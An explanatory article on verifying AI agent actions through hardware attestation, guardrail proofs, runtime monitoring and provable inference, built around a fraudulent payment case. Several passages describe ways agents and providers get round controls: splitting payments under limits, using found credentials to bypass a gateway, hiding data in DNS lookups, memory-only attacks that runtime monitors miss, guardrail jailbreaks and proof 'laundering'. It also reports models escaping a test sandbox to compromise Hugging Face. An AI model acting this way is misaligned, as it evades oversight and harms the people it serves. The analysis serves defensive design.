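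The payment company could instead run the same gateway on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and have both approve each payment, so a forger would need to break both. This helps protect against a flaw in one vendor's design or a leak of its keys. It does less against an owner with an interposer, since Intel and AMD servers both encrypt memory deterministically. TEE.fail worked on both with much the same equipment, though on AMD it captured a program's key rather than the chip's.

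Physical inspection can prevent the theft of a key but is poor at detecting it afterwards. An auditor who opened the server while an interposer was installed would see the device, but the attack takes very little time once the equipment is ready. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes three minutes for TEE.fail, and the forum post on permissionless TEEs gives about 15. The owner could then remove the interposer, and an annual inspection would find an ordinary server even though its key had been stolen.

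An inspection would have to begin with new keys to be worth much. An auditor could check the server, watch the company reset its attestation secrets, record the chip identifier, and lock the machine in a cabinet with tamper-evident seals. Elod, an Intel community forum user who was assessing TEE.fail, asked Intel whether reprovisioning could be combined with a physical audit and seal in roughly this way. The procedure might suit a bank's largest customers. For most companies, renting a machine from a provider the bank already trusts would be cheaper.

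## What does a sound attestation still leave unproven?

Suppose the bank has run every check and found nothing wrong. The processor is genuine, nobody has stolen its key, the approved gateway was running, and the record matches the hardware report. The €40,000 payment was still fraudulent. The policy may have been too weak, or someone may have taken over the gateway after it started. The agent may have acted without going through the gateway. Or every control may have worked, but the language model wrongly treated the invoice as genuine.

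Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE evidence can verify that a workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

### Enforcing an inadequate policy

The company's policy blocks payments above €10,000 to a newly added account. An agent could still send €40,000 to such an account in five payments of €8,000. The gateway would allow all five because each is under the limit, and the record would accurately show the approved policy in "enforce" mode.

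Attestation does make such a weakness easier to find, because the bank can test the five-payment case on its own copy of the attested policy and expect the same answers.

Testing is harder if the company relies on a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls. Many guardrails are language models, and they make mistakes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves a guardrail ran, and measured how much assurance that proof gives. Most of the researchers work at Sahara AI, which published the code.

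The design keeps the developer's agent private and makes the guardrail public by putting the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch, and the developer loads the agent afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent's secret prompts. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and uses record binding, so the TEE's signed report contains a hash of the user's input and the reply.

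The user compares the measurement with the published wrapper and the hash with the conversation. These checks caught every change the researchers made to the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the report (100 trials), and the reply (100 trials).

The system was tested with two guardrails on an OpenClaw agent using GPT-5.1 in an AWS Nitro Enclave. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

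| Step | Without a TEE | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's reply in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's reply in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. That is still only about $140 a month.

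The guardrails' accuracy is a bigger problem than the cost. Llama Guard caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Loki caught 81 percent of the non-factual examples but also rejected 39 percent of the factual ones. The user's proof would be equally valid whether or not the guardrail had judged the message correctly.

Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can test it privately until harmful text gets through, then write the agent's prompt to produce similar text. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail, gives users false advice, and shows them a valid proof-of-guardrail. They warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

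In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, OpenRouter, rather than in the enclave. The measured code fixes which service the wrapper calls, but the user still has to trust that service to run the real Llama Guard.

### What can change after launch

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running gateway leaves its launch measurement unchanged. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, MITRE's draft, deal with this by dividing the evidence into three layers:

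| Layer | Question | General evidence | Evidence for AI workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with good firmware? | Hardware report, firmware versions, debug status | A separate report for each GPU, linked to the CPU's report by related nonces |
| Image | Did the machine load the intended software? | Hashes and signatures of the software, and a log of programs loaded at startup | An integrity check and signature for the model's files, a signed list of approved data sources, and a hash of the guardrail's settings |
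| Runtime | Is the running system still behaving as expected? | Checks on the operating system's kernel, new processes and outgoing connections | A profile of the model server's normal behavior, and a check that it takes documents only from approved sources |

TRACE's runtime field is confusingly named, because the sample record uses it for the platform's name and the launch measurement, which belong to the platform and image layers. A bank that wants evidence from the runtime layer has to ask for it separately.

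By default, the MITRE framework collects runtime evidence every 60 seconds. If a check fails, a key service can withdraw the keys the gateway needs. If no evidence arrives for two intervals, the system counts as failed. An agent can send a payment in far less than 60 seconds, so the framework might detect a failure only after the money has gone.

Some attacks would produce no warning. The monitoring compares a program's behavior with a profile, so an attacker who stays within normal behavior avoids detection. Spina and colleagues write that the monitoring also can't detect attacks that change only a program's data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator. Changing the gateway's "deny" to "allow" in memory is one such attack. The gateway would start no new process and contact no unusual address, because sending payments is its normal job.

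The AI controls also have gaps. Much AI software is written in Python and can load or create code while running, and the measurements may not capture that code. The draft has a place for reports that a model's answers have drifted, but leaves their format to a later version. It describes prompt injection and poisoned training data as largely undetectable by infrastructure attestation.

The framework also limits what the bank can see. A program inside the TEE or right beside it judges the runtime evidence and publishes only a signed verdict. This is reasonable, since kernel checks can involve gigabytes of memory and expose private details, but the bank can't take the raw evidence to a second verifier, as it can with a launch report. The draft partly makes up for this by suggesting that the machine also measure the judging program's settings.

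### Actions outside the gateway

A gateway can record only the calls that reach it. Suppose the company's agent can run commands on its machine and finds the password for the bank's payment service in a file. It can then send a fourth payment directly to the bank. The gateway's chain would still have three entries and pass every check.

One entry can also stand for many actions. If the agent calls a tool that runs scripts, the gateway records a single allowed call, whatever the script does. Measuring the gateway doesn't help, since its record of the call is already accurate.

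To show that the record is complete, the company has to show that the agent had no route around the gateway. It could store the payment credentials only inside the gateway, so that the agent can't use them elsewhere. It could also run the agent in a protected virtual machine whose measured settings allow connections only to the gateway. Jin and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for their wrapper. Since the TEE doesn't measure the agent, developers would be allowed to load only prompts, not code that might bypass the guardrail.

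Runtime monitoring could catch a direct connection to the bank, because the MITRE framework compares outgoing connections with an approved list. But it doesn't inspect the contents of approved connections, so an agent could, for example, hide stolen data in the domain names it looks up.

For payments, the bank's ledger is a better check than any of these. If it shows four payments and the company's records show three, one payment took a route the company didn't record. This works because someone other than the company also records each payment. If the agent copied customer data to a website, there might be no second record to compare.

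#### The argument from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OPAQUE (2026) uses the incident to argue for TRACE, because written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says of future agents that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

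OPAQUE is right that a hardware-backed record could have shown which safeguards were loaded when the evaluation began. But by OPAQUE's own account, the test used intentionally reduced safeguards, so the record would have confirmed a weak configuration that the testers had chosen.

The claim about proving what agents did is much weaker. If the models' environment had included a TRACE gateway, its record would have covered only the tool calls that went through the gateway. That record would have been complete only if the sandbox had closed every other route, but the models found an unexpected way out. TRACE might still have helped investigators by giving them a trustworthy list of the gateway's calls to compare with Hugging Face's own logs. But those logs, not the TRACE record, would have been the evidence of the attack.

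### Was the model's answer right?

Even a complete record doesn't show that the model's answer was correct. If a fraudster changed the bank details on an invoice before the agent read it, the model may have processed the false document without error. No signature or proof can detect the change, but a phone call to the real supplier might.

A bank can check a narrower claim, that a particular model produced this reply from this input, without trusting any chip. It can either verify a cryptographic proof of the computation or run the model again.

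#### Proving the computation

The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, the provider produces a proof that the committed model turns this input into this output. The bank can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it doesn't reveal the weights.

Some of these systems are built on a method called sumcheck. A model's calculations are mostly long sums, which the provider's software expresses as the values of a polynomial g at every combination of zeros and ones. With two variables, it claims a total T:

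`T = g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1)`

With 40 variables there would be about a trillion terms, far too many for the bank to add up. Instead, the provider sends a polynomial with one variable:

`s(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1)`

The bank's software checks that s(0) + s(1) equals T. It then picks a random number r, and the provider has to show that g(r,0) + g(r,1) equals s(r). Each round removes one variable, until the bank only has to check g at one random point, which it can do using the commitments. A provider that lied about T has to send a false polynomial, which can match the true one at only a few points. If the bank picks r from about 2^124 possible values, that provider has almost no chance of passing the checks.

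The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *TopLoc* (2025) gives an estimate of about 23 days for an earlier method to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that processes about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system from the company MoonMath.ai that uses sumcheck.

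| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second (4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds) |
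| Extra GPU time | 72 to 94 times that of ordinary processing | 41 to 50 times that of its own serving software |
| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The figures for extra GPU time aren't directly comparable, because the two teams measured against different software. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, acknowledges that FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter on models like Llama 4 Maverick, which use only part of their network for each token.

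Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. That is trivial for a €40,000 payment, but a company whose agents made 10,000 4,096-token requests a day would pay $640 a day. Sable also suits only models whose weights are already public, since about 19,000 proofs would reveal those weights.

A third company, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its results as alpha.

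The main weakness of all three systems is that they prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail a strict check.

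The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers, but that version is somewhat less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's top choice at 86.3 percent of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, its versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points below the originals. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve with its commercial Claude models, so the payment company couldn't currently get such a proof for a Claude agent.

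In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation. If at least half of the work is bad, each sample has at least an even chance of hitting a bad part, so a cheating provider has at most a 1 in 2^105 chance of passing 105 samples. Even if the provider tried 2^64 versions of the proof, its chance of success would be at most 1 in 2^41.

The weakness is Song's default threshold, which would let a provider skip just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples instead of 105, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype is also at an early stage and needs 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose another sampling method because full proofs take so much computation.

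#### Running the model again

The bank could re-run the same model on the same input and compare the replies. This seems simpler, needs no special mathematics and takes about as much computing as the original request, but even an honest provider's reply may not match.

One reason is sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software usually uses these probabilities to pick one at random. To get the same reply, the bank needs the same random numbers. Sokolov notes that the starting seed is enough only if the software resets its random-number generator and uses a fixed algorithm. Otherwise the bank also needs the generator's exact state when the reply began.

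Turning off randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, because rounding makes the result of a floating-point sum depend on the order of its terms. In common 32-bit arithmetic:

`(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0`

`(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1`

In the first line, the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly and rounds it back to 100,000,000. GPUs split long sums into parts, and Solberg notes that the order of addition can change with the software and with how many requests the GPU handles together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores, and every later token then depends on a different text.

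The published version of the 2025 paper, *TOPLOC*, allows for these differences. The provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The bank runs the model over the finished text and checks whether its own values are close enough. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. The fingerprints for a 2,000-token reply would take up about 16 KB, roughly a thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof for a text half as long.

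The fingerprint alone may not be enough, because of a trick Song calls "laundering". A provider generates the reply with a cheap model, then runs the expensive one over the finished text. The internal values would be genuine, even though the expensive model didn't write the reply. The bank therefore also has to check whether the expensive model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

The bigger obstacle is access, because to re-run a request the bank needs the model's weights, the full input including any hidden instructions, and usually the random seed. A company that runs an open-weight model can provide all of these, though the bank would also need enough hardware to run the model. If the payment agent uses Claude, only Anthropic could repeat the computation.
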